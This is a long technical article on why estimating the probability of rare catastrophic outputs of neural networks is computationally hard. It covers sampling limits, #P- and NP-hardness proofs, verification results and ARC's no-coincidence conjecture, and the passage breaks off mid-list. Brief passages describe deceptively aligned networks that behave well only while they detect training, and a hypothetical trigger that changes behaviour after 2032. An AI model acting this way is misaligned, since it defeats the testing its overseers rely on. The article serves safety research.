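# Computational hardness of estimating rare neural network outputs, and the no-coincidence conjecture

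## The estimation problem and the terms it needs

Rare-output estimation is the problem of estimating how often a neural network produces a certain kind of output when that output is too rare for random sampling to find a single case. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good on typical inputs. A trained network may still respond acceptably to a billion requests and disastrously to another that nobody has tried. The frequency of disastrous requests is a definite number, but whether anyone can compute it, even roughly, is partly a question of machine learning and partly one of computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation a problem requires.

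To state the problem exactly, take a network M that maps each input x to an output M(x), a probability distribution D over inputs, and a test C that assigns 1 to any output with the property of interest and 0 to every other output. The quantity to estimate is the output probability

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn at random from D.

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the task in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They called it low probability estimation and tried out several methods on small language models (networks that predict the next word or word fragment of a text). The definition treats the network as deterministic, but it also covers networks that make random choices, because the random bits can be counted as part of the input, as Hilton pointed out in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). It therefore covers the probability that one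 fixed request draws a harmful reply, the kind of probability that Angell, Singhal and colleagues set out to measure in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

D and C both need a formal specification, but this is less demanding than it may sound. D could be the uniform distribution over strings of hexadecimal characters, or the distribution of text produced by a second network. For C, Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an example of making a vague property exact. It defines "M writes buggy code" as the event that the language model GPT-4, when asked whether M's output contains bugs, gives a reply ending in YES. A formally specified C can still be inaccurate. If C misses some disasters, p is the probability of only those it catches, and building a reliable test for catastrophe is a separate, unsolved problem.

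Estimating p matters even when p is tiny, partly because companies now run language models at a scale where a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ may still occur thousands of times a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). The more important reason is that p depends on D, and D changes once a network is deployed. An output that almost never occurred under the old inputs can then become common. This can happen because users search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, or because the network has learned a goal that matches the intended one only on the training inputs. It can also happen because the network is deceptively aligned, which means that it behaves well only while it detects signs that it is still in training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI safety theory, framed the task this way.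 Later work has taken it up, including *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which follows Wu and Hilton's setting for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

An audience member asked Hilton why the probability on today's inputs should be informative if the worry is that the inputs will change. Hilton replied that the testers should choose D with the change in mind. In his example, a network infers the current year from whatever it reads, behaves as intended if that year is before 2032, and otherwise does something else entirely. To trigger this directly, testers would have to forge documents from 2032 well enough to fool the network. With an estimator, they can instead randomise the details they cannot get right, such as the name of the president, so that D contains a convincing forgery somewhere, and then estimate how often the trigger would fire on D.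 The plan in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is then to train the network until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC concedes that this may miss a behaviour triggered only by one particular input that the testers do not know about and could not construct. D may give that input no weight, in which case p would not reflect the risk.

### Why sampling fails

The natural way to estimate p is to draw n inputs from D, run the network on each, and report the fraction of runs with the property. This fraction is correct on average, and its expected squared error, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* takes as the standard for any rival method to meet, is the variance of a single run divided by n. A single run gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), or very nearly p when p is small. The standard error of the estimate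 is therefore about √(p/n). Suppose one asks for a standard error of 10% of p. Then

√(p/n) = p/10, and so n = 100/p.

For p = 10⁻⁹ this comes to 10¹¹ runs. The rule requires enough runs to produce about a hundred hits. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a matching figure for a larger probability, some 10⁷ runs for 10% accuracy at p ≈ 10⁻⁵. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* allows 10⁶ runs for a probability of 10⁻⁵, which produces about ten hits and a standard error of about a third of p. Accepting a larger error in this way does not help much when p is 10⁻¹⁵.

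With too few runs, the estimate will probably be zero. With Hilton's illustrative budget of a billion runs, the chance of seeing no hits is about 37% at p = 10⁻⁹ and 99.9% at p = 10⁻¹². A tester who has seen no hits cannot tell 10⁻¹² from 10⁻⁴⁰, or from a network that never misbehaves. If p is 10⁻¹², an estimate of zero is off by only a trillionth, so it has a small *additive error*, meaning that it lies within a fixed distance of p, such as 0.01. But the tester needs a small *multiplicative error*, meaning that the estimate is within a fixed factor of p, say between half and twice its value, and zero is not within any fixed factor of a positive p.

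One can often search for bad inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up. Importance sampling, for instance, draws inputs from a distribution tilted towards suspicious ones and then corrects the estimate for the tilt. But any such method must eventually find at least one bad input, and for some networks that could be hopeless. ARC's example is SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles an input of any length into 256 bits. If the "catastrophe" is that the output equals one particular string, finding an input that causes it is computationally infeasible, but its probability is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. Estimating how often something happens can therefore be easier than finding a case of it.

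### Terms from complexity theory

If the inputs are strings of n bits and D is uniform, running the network on all 2ⁿ inputs gives p exactly. For n = 100, this takes about 10³⁰ runs. Complexity theory distinguishes algorithms whose number of steps grows exponentially, like this one, from those that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. For example, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a route connects two towns on a map. For an estimator of p, the input is the description of the network, including its weights, and of D and C.

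A logical formula makes most of the other terms concrete. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* offers this one, in which each of the five variables may be true or false:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Whether some assignment of the variables makes the whole formula true is a yes-or-no question. For this formula the answer is yes, because setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to true works whatever the values of the other two. Finding such an assignment may be hard when a formula has thousands of variables, but checking one is easy. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate (here the assignment) that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) compares such a question to a crossword, which is much harder to solve than to check. Most researchers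 believe that some questions in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. Whether this network ever produces the catastrophic output is also a question in NP, since a single bad input certifies the "yes".

The class *coNP* is the counterpart of NP, consisting of the yes-or-no questions for which one can verify a "no" in polynomial time (Ludden, *NP Part b*, lecture slides). "Is this formula true under every assignment?" belongs to coNP because one failing assignment refutes it. So does "Is this network free of catastrophic outputs?", because one input that produces such an output proves the answer is "no". It is far from obvious what short, checkable evidence could prove a "yes", since that claim covers all 2ⁿ inputs.

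*#P* (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting certificates, rather than deciding whether one exists. For example, counting the satisfying assignments of the formula above is a #P problem, and the answer is 20 out of 32. An assignment chosen at random therefore satisfies the formula with probability 20/32, or 5/8. Arora and Barak introduce the class with a similar case, a network of n nodes in which each node fails with probability 1/2. The probability that a path survives between two given points is the number of surviving subnetworks that contain such a path, divided by 2ⁿ. The output probability p has the same form whenever D is uniform over n-bit strings, because 2ⁿ × p is then the number of bad inputs. Counting certificates also shows whether any exist, so it is at least as hard as the corresponding NP problem.

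A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another, so that a method for solving the second also solves the first. The second problem is then at least as hard as the first. For example, we can check whether a party includes ten mutual strangers by swapping "acquainted" and "unacquainted" for every pair of guests and looking for ten mutual acquaintances. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Cook and Levin independently discovered around 1971 that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-hard, which is why such formulas appear throughout the subject.

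An *oracle* is an imagined subroutine that answers any instance of a given problem in one step. It lets us ask what else would become easy if that problem were easy. An NP oracle determines whether a solution exists to any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. With an NP oracle, we could find a satisfying assignment of a five-variable formula, if it has one, in at most six queries. We first ask whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, we ask whether it remains satisfiable with x₁ true, set x₁ to true if so and false otherwise, and repeat for each remaining variable. A problem is *#P-hard* if an oracle for it would let us solve every problem in #P in polynomial time.

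All these labels describe the *worst case*. An algorithm with a worst-case guarantee succeeds on every instance of a problem, and a problem counts as hard if no fast algorithm does so. An *average-case* guarantee covers only most instances drawn from a stated distribution, so Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, define an average-case problem as a pair consisting of a problem and a distribution. For example, if a formula has k clauses of three distinct variables each, and a coin flip decides where every "not" goes, then the average proportion of satisfying assignments is exactly (7/8)ᵏ. For a formula designed to have many solutions, or none, that figure may be far from the true proportion. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it as a major open question whether the existence of problems in NP that are hard in the worst case would imply that some problems in NP are hard on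 average.

"Worst case" and "average case" can be confusing here because two distributions are involved. D is a distribution over the inputs to a single network and is used to define p, whereas an average-case guarantee for an estimator concerns a distribution over networks. When Hilton describes rare-output estimation in terms of worst-case behaviour, he means the worst inputs to one network, while a complexity theorist who calls estimating p hard in the worst case means the worst networks. Trained networks are also not random draws from any convenient distribution, and the Alignment Research Center warns that treating one as a random network would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe.

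### Two questions

One question is whether p is intractable to estimate in the worst case. Another is whether every surprising regularity in a network's behaviour has a short explanation that would help with the estimate. The answer to both could be yes, because worst-case intractability requires only that no fast algorithm handles every network. An algorithm could still do well if given the right extra information about a particular network.

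The small formula above shows what such information might be. Each of its three clauses is true with probability 7/8, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about 0.67. The true probability is 0.625. The difference has a short explanation. Any two of the clauses share a variable that is negated in one and not in the other, so no assignment can make both false. The probabilities that each clause is false, 1/8 each, therefore add up to 3/8, and the formula is true with probability 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

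An explanation can help far more than that. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a test C that outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶, so p is 10⁻¹⁸. Blind sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to see the event once, but someone who knows the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, with about 3 × 10⁶ runs in total, and multiply them. (Both figures allow for only about one hit per event, and decent accuracy would take at least a hundred times as many runs.) Real networks are unlikely to be this simple, and ARC expects explanations that may be as large as the network itself and as unreadable to humans.

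The existence of such explanations is an assumption. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, and ARC has formalized a version of this no-coincidence principle as a conjecture about circuits. Even if such a conjecture is true, it leaves open how to find the explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena themselves.

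## Theorems on exact computation: why it is #P-hard

A network can be wired to check whether an assignment satisfies a logical formula. The probability p that it accepts a random assignment is the proportion of assignments that satisfy the formula, so a method for computing p exactly for every network could also count the solutions of every formula. Leslie Valiant, who introduced the class #P in 1979, showed that this kind of counting is as hard as any problem in the class. The proof for networks adds only a few sums and comparisons.

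### A network that checks a formula

For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), with 1 for true and 0 for false, the network has three inputs, one hidden unit for each clause and one output unit. The two hidden units and the output unit are threshold units. Each outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The unit for (x₁ or x₂) should fire when at least one variable is 1, so it computes x₁ + x₂ and has threshold 1. In the clause (not x₁ or x₃), the number of true terms is (1 − x₁) + x₃. This is at least 1 exactly when x₃ − x₁ is at least 0, so the unit has weight −1 on x₁, weight 1 on x₃ and threshold 0. The output unit adds the two results and has threshold 2, so it fires only when both clauses hold.

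| x₁ x₂ x₃ | x₁ + x₂ (threshold 1) | x₃ − x₁ (threshold 0) | Clauses that hold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | second only | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | second only | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | both | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | both | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | −1 | first only | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | both | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | −1 | first only | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 0 | both | 1 |

The network outputs 1 on four of the eight inputs, so p = 4/8 = 1/2 when D is uniform.

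The same recipe works for any formula made of clauses joined by "and". Suppose it has n variables and k clauses. The unit for a clause has weight 1 on each variable that appears plainly, weight −1 on each variable that appears with a "not", and threshold 1 minus the number of "nots". The output unit has weight 1 on every clause unit and threshold k. The whole network has k + 1 units, so writing it down takes polynomial time, and

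p = (number of solutions) / 2ⁿ.

Multiplying p by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions, so computing p exactly is #P-hard. An estimate of p with an error below half of 2⁻ⁿ is enough to find this number, because it is a whole number and we can multiply the estimate by 2ⁿ and round.

Counting a network's bad inputs is also in #P when the inputs are strings of bits, because each bad input is a certificate. The counting problem is therefore *#P-complete*, meaning that it belongs to #P and is as hard as anything in it. This hardness does not depend on large or finely tuned weights, since the construction uses only 1, 0 and −1. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that a closely related problem is #P-complete for multilayer networks, even when all weights are small integers. In that problem, some of the input bits are fixed, and the task is to count the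 ways to fill in the rest without changing the output.

Many networks use ReLU units instead of threshold units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), which is its weighted sum z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If a clause has s true terms, then max(0, 1 − s) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For the formula above, the two hidden units compute max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₃), and the output is 2 minus their sum. On 0/1 inputs, this equals 2 for the same four inputs as before, so the test C checks whether the output is 2 (or k, in general).

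### The published proofs

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, proved the result for binarized networks, which have weights of 1 or −1 and units that output one of two values. Their interest was in security. They wanted to know, for example, how many images with a hidden trigger a sabotaged classifier would assign to the attacker's chosen label. They define the task as counting the inputs that satisfy a stated property. (Their counting tool, NPAQ, aims at approximate counts.)

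Their proof uses the clause construction with −1 in place of 0, which changes the thresholds. If a clause has m terms, the signed sum is −m when all are false and at least −m + 2 otherwise, so the unit should add m − 1 and fire when the result is at least 0. The printed proof adds m, which would make the unit fire on every input. It also gives each occurrence of a variable its own input, but the counts match only if all occurrences share one input. Both slips are easy to repair. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) uses a single input per variable and the correct constant, which is 2 for a clause of three terms. It proves only that deciding whether a suitable input exists is NP-complete, but each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input of the network, so the construction also preserves counts.

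*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference for ReLU networks. It defines the *violation rate* as the proportion of allowed inputs on which the network violates a safety property. This rate equals p when the inputs are uniformly distributed. The hardness proof builds on an earlier proof by Katz and co-authors that deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete. The counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, since a reduction may turn one solution into many or merge several into one. Marzari and colleagues observe that the earlier reduction matches solutions to violations one to one.

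They also tried to compute the violation rate exactly. Their algorithm uses a verifier, a program that decides whether an input of a given kind exists, to check whether a region of the input space contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the region has no violations, its violation rate is 0%, and if it has no safe inputs, the rate is 100%. Otherwise the algorithm splits the region in half and repeats. For a toy network with two inputs on a grid of 10,201 points, it finds 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%. On networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, exact counting had produced no answer after 24 hours, even though these networks are tiny by current standards. The timeout is consistent with the theorem but proves nothing about other algorithms.

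### Expected predictions and SHAP

Separate research on explaining predictions met the same obstacle. SHAP is a popular method that scores each input feature's contribution to a model's prediction. The score is the change in the expected prediction when one learns the feature's value, averaged over all orders in which one could learn the features. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, computing these scores is as hard as computing the model's expected prediction E[F], up to polynomial factors.

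The first half of the proof computes E[F] from the scores. For any input x, the scores add up to F(x) − E[F], so subtracting their sum from F(x) gives E[F]. The second half computes each score from expectations. With n binary features, it computes the expectation under n + 1 slightly altered distributions and solves n + 1 linear equations to recover the terms that make up a score.

If F is 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, E[F] is p. If F(x) is instead the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to the request x, E[F] is again p, which now includes the model's own randomness. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing E[F] is #P-hard even for logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and even when D is uniform. They reduce from counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. A neural network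 with sigmoid units is built from logistic regressions, so computing E[F] for it is at least as hard. The computation is easy for decision trees. Each input follows exactly one path from root to leaf, so one can multiply the probability of each path by the output at its leaf and add the results.

Their list of cases where counting solutions is #P-hard also includes formulas with two variables per clause and no "not" anywhere, such as (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). Setting every variable to true always satisfies such a formula. So for some networks, a tester can write down a bad input immediately but still has no efficient way to compute p exactly.

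### Language models

Computing the probability of a language model's next token (a word or word fragment) is easy, but computing the probability that the finished text has a given property can be hard. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". The obvious method adds up the probabilities of all texts with that ending, and their number grows exponentially with the length.

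Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing such a probability is #P-hard in general. Given a formula with m variables, they define a model that first writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model then checks whether these bits satisfy the formula. It stops if they do, and writes one more symbol before stopping if they don't. The probability that the text has length m + 1, counting the end marker as a token, is therefore the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. The model's random choices serve as the random input here, and the property is simple, since it concerns only where the text ends.

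The theorem covers models whose next-token probabilities are computable in polynomial time. It does not mention transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, but extending it to them seems to require only a small additional argument. A transformer's attention layers can gather the m bits at one position, and its feed-forward layers can then evaluate the clauses as in the construction above. A transformer never gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but large enough weights would make the error too small to affect the rounded count. This is a sketch, and a full proof would have to deal with numerical precision.

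Even the probability of one fixed string can be hard to compute. A model can usually produce the same string through several token sequences, for instance by writing a word as one token or as two fragments, and the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, again by encoding a formula so that the number of its solutions can be calculated from the sum.

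Exact computation is easy when a model's memory of the past is small. In a Markov model, the next symbol depends only on which of a fixed number of states the model is in. As Pachet and Roy explain, one can then process the text from left to right, keeping a running total for each state instead of one for each possible text. Similarly, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) finds that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which are functions built by multiplying many small arrays of numbers, but efficient when the arrays form a chain. A language model that can attend to everything it has written has no similarly small summary of the past.

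### Continuous inputs

Language models read discrete tokens, but networks for images or sensors take inputs that are effectively real numbers. The ReLU construction fails if we simply let the inputs take any value from 0 to 1. For the example formula, the input (½, ½, ½) gives an output of 2 even though it corresponds to no assignment.

One repair is to round the inputs first, as Goyal and Dutta do for pixel values between 0 and 255 with an extra layer of threshold units that fire at 127.5. If each input is uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold is ½, the rounded values are independent fair coin flips, so p is again the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1, but two ReLU units can produce a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width δ. The chance that any of the n inputs falls on its ramp is at most nδ, so p changes by at most that much. With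 δ = 4⁻ⁿ and at least three variables, the change is less than half of 2⁻ⁿ, so rounding 2ⁿp to the nearest integer still recovers the count. The largest weights then have about 2n binary digits, so the network's description remains short.

Another proof uses the volume of a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon or polyhedron. A polytope is the set of points x that satisfy a list of linear inequalities a·x ≤ b. A network can have one ReLU unit max(0, a·x − b) for each inequality and output their sum, which is 0 exactly when x lies in the polytope. If inputs are drawn uniformly from a cube of volume 1 that contains the polytope, the probability of the output 0 is the polytope's volume. *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that computing the volume of an explicitly given polytope is #P-hard. Computing p exactly is therefore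 #P-hard even with a single hidden layer.

Exact computation remains hard even when the inputs cannot interact inside the network. In a neural additive model, each input feature has its own small network, and the classifier compares a weighted sum of their outputs with a threshold. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that computing the fraction of inputs that receive a given classification is #P-complete for these models, for both discrete and continuous inputs. For discrete inputs, the problem becomes tractable when the coefficients in the weighted sum are small integers, but they find no similar tractable case for continuous inputs.

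Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that a different problem is #P-hard: counting the regions on which a ReLU network behaves as a linear function. Their result does not settle the complexity of computing p, because p depends on the volumes of the bad regions, not their number.

### How hard #P-hard is

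Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that an oracle for #P is far more powerful than it may appear. His theorem concerns questions that nest "some" and "every". "Does some input make this network misbehave?" contains one "some" and belongs to NP. "Is there some change to ten of the weights after which every input is safe?" is apparently harder, because even checking a proposed change means answering a question about all inputs. It belongs to the next level, the problems that NP could solve with a coNP oracle. Further alternations of "some" and "every" give further levels, and all the levels together are called the *polynomial hierarchy*. Most complexity theorists believe that each level contains problems that the levels below it do not.

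Toda's theorem states that a polynomial-time algorithm with a #P oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing p exactly would supply such an oracle, so it would make every problem in the hierarchy, not only those in NP, solvable in polynomial time. The theorem also makes it unlikely that an NP oracle suffices for computing p exactly in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could then solve every problem in the hierarchy, and the higher levels would add no new problems.

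Toda's proof uses random choices to turn any question in the hierarchy into one about whether some formula has an odd or even number of solutions. It then uses one exact count to settle that question and remove the randomness. Both steps depend on the last binary digits of a count, which an approximate count loses first.

### Hand-built networks and unnecessary digits

The proofs use artificial networks whose weights are chosen to encode a difficult formula, not learned through training. The theorems concern the worst case, so they leave open whether exact computation is also hard for trained networks.

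This is only limited reassurance, because the difficulty can also come from the distribution D. Suppose a trained network takes a formula and an assignment as input and always classifies correctly whether the assignment satisfies the formula. If D fixes a difficult formula and chooses the assignment at random, computing the probability of a "yes" means counting the formula's solutions, even though nobody built the formula into the weights. The argument requires the network to never make a mistake, which is a strong assumption for a trained network, but it does not require the network to be strange in any other way.

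The more serious limitation is that safety does not need an exact answer. An estimate with a small multiplicative error would be enough for a tester, and that can be easy to get even when the exact answer is hard to compute. For example, adding "or x₀" to every clause of a formula, where x₀ is a new variable, gives a formula that is true whenever x₀ is true and otherwise behaves like the original. If the original's proportion of solutions is p, the new formula's is ½ + p/2. Computing this number exactly is as hard as computing p, but 10,000 random samples will estimate it with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

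## Theorems on approximation: additive and multiplicative error

Random sampling achieves a small additive error for every network, whatever its size and weights. The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent samples lies far from its expected value. If p̂ is the fraction of hits in n runs, then

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep the chance of a larger error below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

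n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs, regardless of the number of inputs or weights. At the same error, about 72,500 runs reduce the chance of failure to one in a million. Reducing the error to 0.0001 at the same confidence takes 10,000 times as many runs. *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism* (2021) calls an algorithm with this kind of guarantee an (ε, δ)-additive approximation.

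For tiny p the additive guarantee is worthless, because a tester can meet it by always answering zero without running the network. Answering zero is hard to beat even on mean squared error, the measure ARC uses. If p = 10⁻⁹, its squared error is p², or 10⁻¹⁸. An estimate from n = 10⁶ samples has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n, or about 10⁻¹⁵, which is a thousand times larger. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the samples contain no hit, and the estimate is also zero. In the remaining case a single hit makes the estimate 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high, and these overestimates account for nearly all of the mean squared error. Sampling has a lower error than answering zero only when n exceeds about 1/p, here a billion.

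But the tester who saw no hits in a million samples can rule out values of p above about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, whereas the lazy tester can rule out nothing. Mean squared error does not reflect this difference, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a different score for rare-event estimates, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest for an estimator that reports the true probability, and it is designed for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude. The new score helps in comparing estimators but does not reduce the computation needed to produce a good estimate.

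### Multiplicative error

An estimate r is within a factor F of p if p/F ≤ r ≤ Fp. Both bounds are 0 when p is 0 and positive when p is positive, so r is 0 exactly when p is. An estimator with any finite F, even a million, therefore shows whether the network has a bad input. If the network checks whether its input satisfies a logical formula, this means deciding whether the formula has a solution, so multiplicative approximation is NP-hard.

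Allowing the estimator to make random choices and occasionally fail does not help much. Baluta and colleagues point out that an efficient randomized scheme of this kind would imply NP = RP, which few complexity theorists believe. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which some randomized polynomial-time algorithm never gives a false "yes" and finds a true "yes" at least half the time. *Relating counting complexity to non-uniform probability measures* (2017) sketches a proof of the converse, that NP = RP would give every problem in #P an efficient randomized approximation scheme.

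Estimating p within a factor of 10¹⁵ is hard even when p is never 0. Suppose we add 100 input bits to a network with n input bits. The new network ignores the extra bits, except that the input consisting entirely of 1s always counts as bad. If the original network had no bad input, the new p is exactly 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁰⁾. If it had at least one, the new p is at least 2⁻ⁿ, because the extra bits can take any of their 2¹⁰⁰ values. The two cases differ by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so an estimate within a factor of 10¹⁵ would reveal whether the original network had a bad input.

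The NP-hardness theorem leaves open whether some method could be a million times faster than sampling at p = 10⁻¹². Unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, the theorem rules out a method that stays efficient for all networks as bad inputs become exponentially rare. But if a tester cares only about values of p above 10⁻¹², 10¹⁴ runs are enough for a relative standard error of 10%, and complexity theory counts any fixed number of runs as efficient, even an impractically large one.

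### The verification problem

Deciding whether a network has a bad input is the central task of neural network verification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) claimed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and the outputs of interest. The proof turns a formula into a network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

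One gap concerned membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used a bad input as the certificate, but an input made of real numbers could need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead records whether each ReLU unit is in its zero part or its linear part. Once these choices are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether there is a bad input consistent with them. Verification is therefore easy for networks with few ReLU units. Ten units, for example, allow at most 1,024 combinations, each requiring one linear program.

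The other gap was in the proof of hardness, which has to force real-valued inputs to behave like the truth values 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues computed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for each input x between 0 and 1, with ε very small, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to admit only values of x near 0 or 1. But x = 2ε gives 0, which passes, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance from x to ½, and required it to equal ½. Only 0 and 1 pass this test. They also proved that verification remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

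For continuous inputs, the hardness of verification does not by itself imply the hardness of estimation. The bad inputs in Sälzer and Lange's construction are isolated points, so their probability under a uniform distribution is 0 even when the formula has solutions. Multiplicative approximation is still NP-hard for continuous inputs, because a network with threshold units can round its inputs first, as in the exact case. Then p is positive exactly when the formula has a solution.

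Katz and colleagues verified useful properties of actual networks despite the worst-case hardness. They tested the collision-avoidance networks from ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units, for robustness to small changes in the input. The checks took from about a second to four hours, and the search always split on far fewer than 300 units. Marzari and colleagues could not count the bad inputs exactly within 24 hours on networks from the same family. The two groups checked different properties, but the contrast fits the theory, in which finding one bad input is easier than counting them all.

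*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves a stronger hardness result, that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. Quantized networks store numbers with few bits to save memory and time. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. It contains NP and the polynomial hierarchy, and most researchers believe it is larger than either.

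The result depends on an unusual measure of a network's size, the length of a description that gives the bit-width in binary. The proof uses numbers with 2ᵏ bits, where k is the number of "for every" variables in the logical statement to be encoded. The description stays short even when a single input would fill more memory than exists, but nobody deploys such a network. If each number has 8 bits, running the network on one input takes polynomial time, so a bad input is again a short certificate and the problem is in NP again, as long as the output property is easy to check. The specification language is also richer than usual because it allows logical operations on whole strings of bits, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem therefore gives little reason to think that the 8-bit networks now in use are harder to verify, in this sense, than their real-valued counterparts.

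### Coarse factors are as hard as fine ones

In the worst case, estimating a probability to within a factor of 1,000 is no easier than estimating it more accurately, because we can get a more accurate estimate by applying the crude estimator to many copies of the network.

A larger network can run M on k independent inputs and produce a bad output exactly when all k copies do. This takes one extra threshold unit, which adds up the k outputs and fires when the total is k. The larger network produces a bad output with probability pᵏ. If r is within a factor F of pᵏ, then the kth root of r is within a factor F^(1/k) of p. With F = 2 and k = 70, the root is within 1% of p, since 2^(1/70) is about 1.0099. With F = 1,000, the same accuracy takes 700 copies.

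Even an approximation factor that grows very quickly with the size of the network would be enough. Suppose M has 100 input bits and we make a million copies, which gives the larger network N = 10⁸ input bits. If we estimate the larger network's probability within a factor of 2^√N, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the millionth root of that estimate is within a factor of 2^0.01 of p, an error of about 0.7%. So if a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the probability this coarsely for all networks, then a polynomial-time algorithm can also approximate it very finely for all networks.

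The argument assumes that the estimator accepts the combined network. A method tailored to trained transformers might give a rough answer for one model but fail on a conjunction of 70 copies, so a crude estimator could still exist for some restricted class of networks that has no precise one. The combined probability is also extremely small, at 10⁻⁶³⁰ for p = 10⁻⁹ and 70 copies, so the argument does not offer a way to improve a sampling method.

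### "Or of ands" formulas

Some networks do allow efficient multiplicative approximation. Consider the formula

(x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃).

Making any one clause true is enough to satisfy the formula, so finding a solution is trivial and the reduction from satisfiability does not apply. Counting the solutions of such "or of ands" formulas exactly is still #P-complete, but Richard Karp and Michael Luby found an efficient randomized approximation in 1983. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes the method as sampling from a union of simple sets while correcting for their overlap. Suppose the formula above has a fourth variable, x₄, that appears in neither clause. The method then works as follows.

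1. Count the solutions of each clause separately. Each clause fixes two of the four variables, so it has 4 solutions, and the total is 8. This total counts an assignment twice if it makes both clauses true.
2. Pick a clause at random, with probability proportional to its number of solutions. Set its variables so that it is true, and flip a coin for each of the other variables.
3. Record a success if the chosen clause is the first one in the formula that the assignment makes true.
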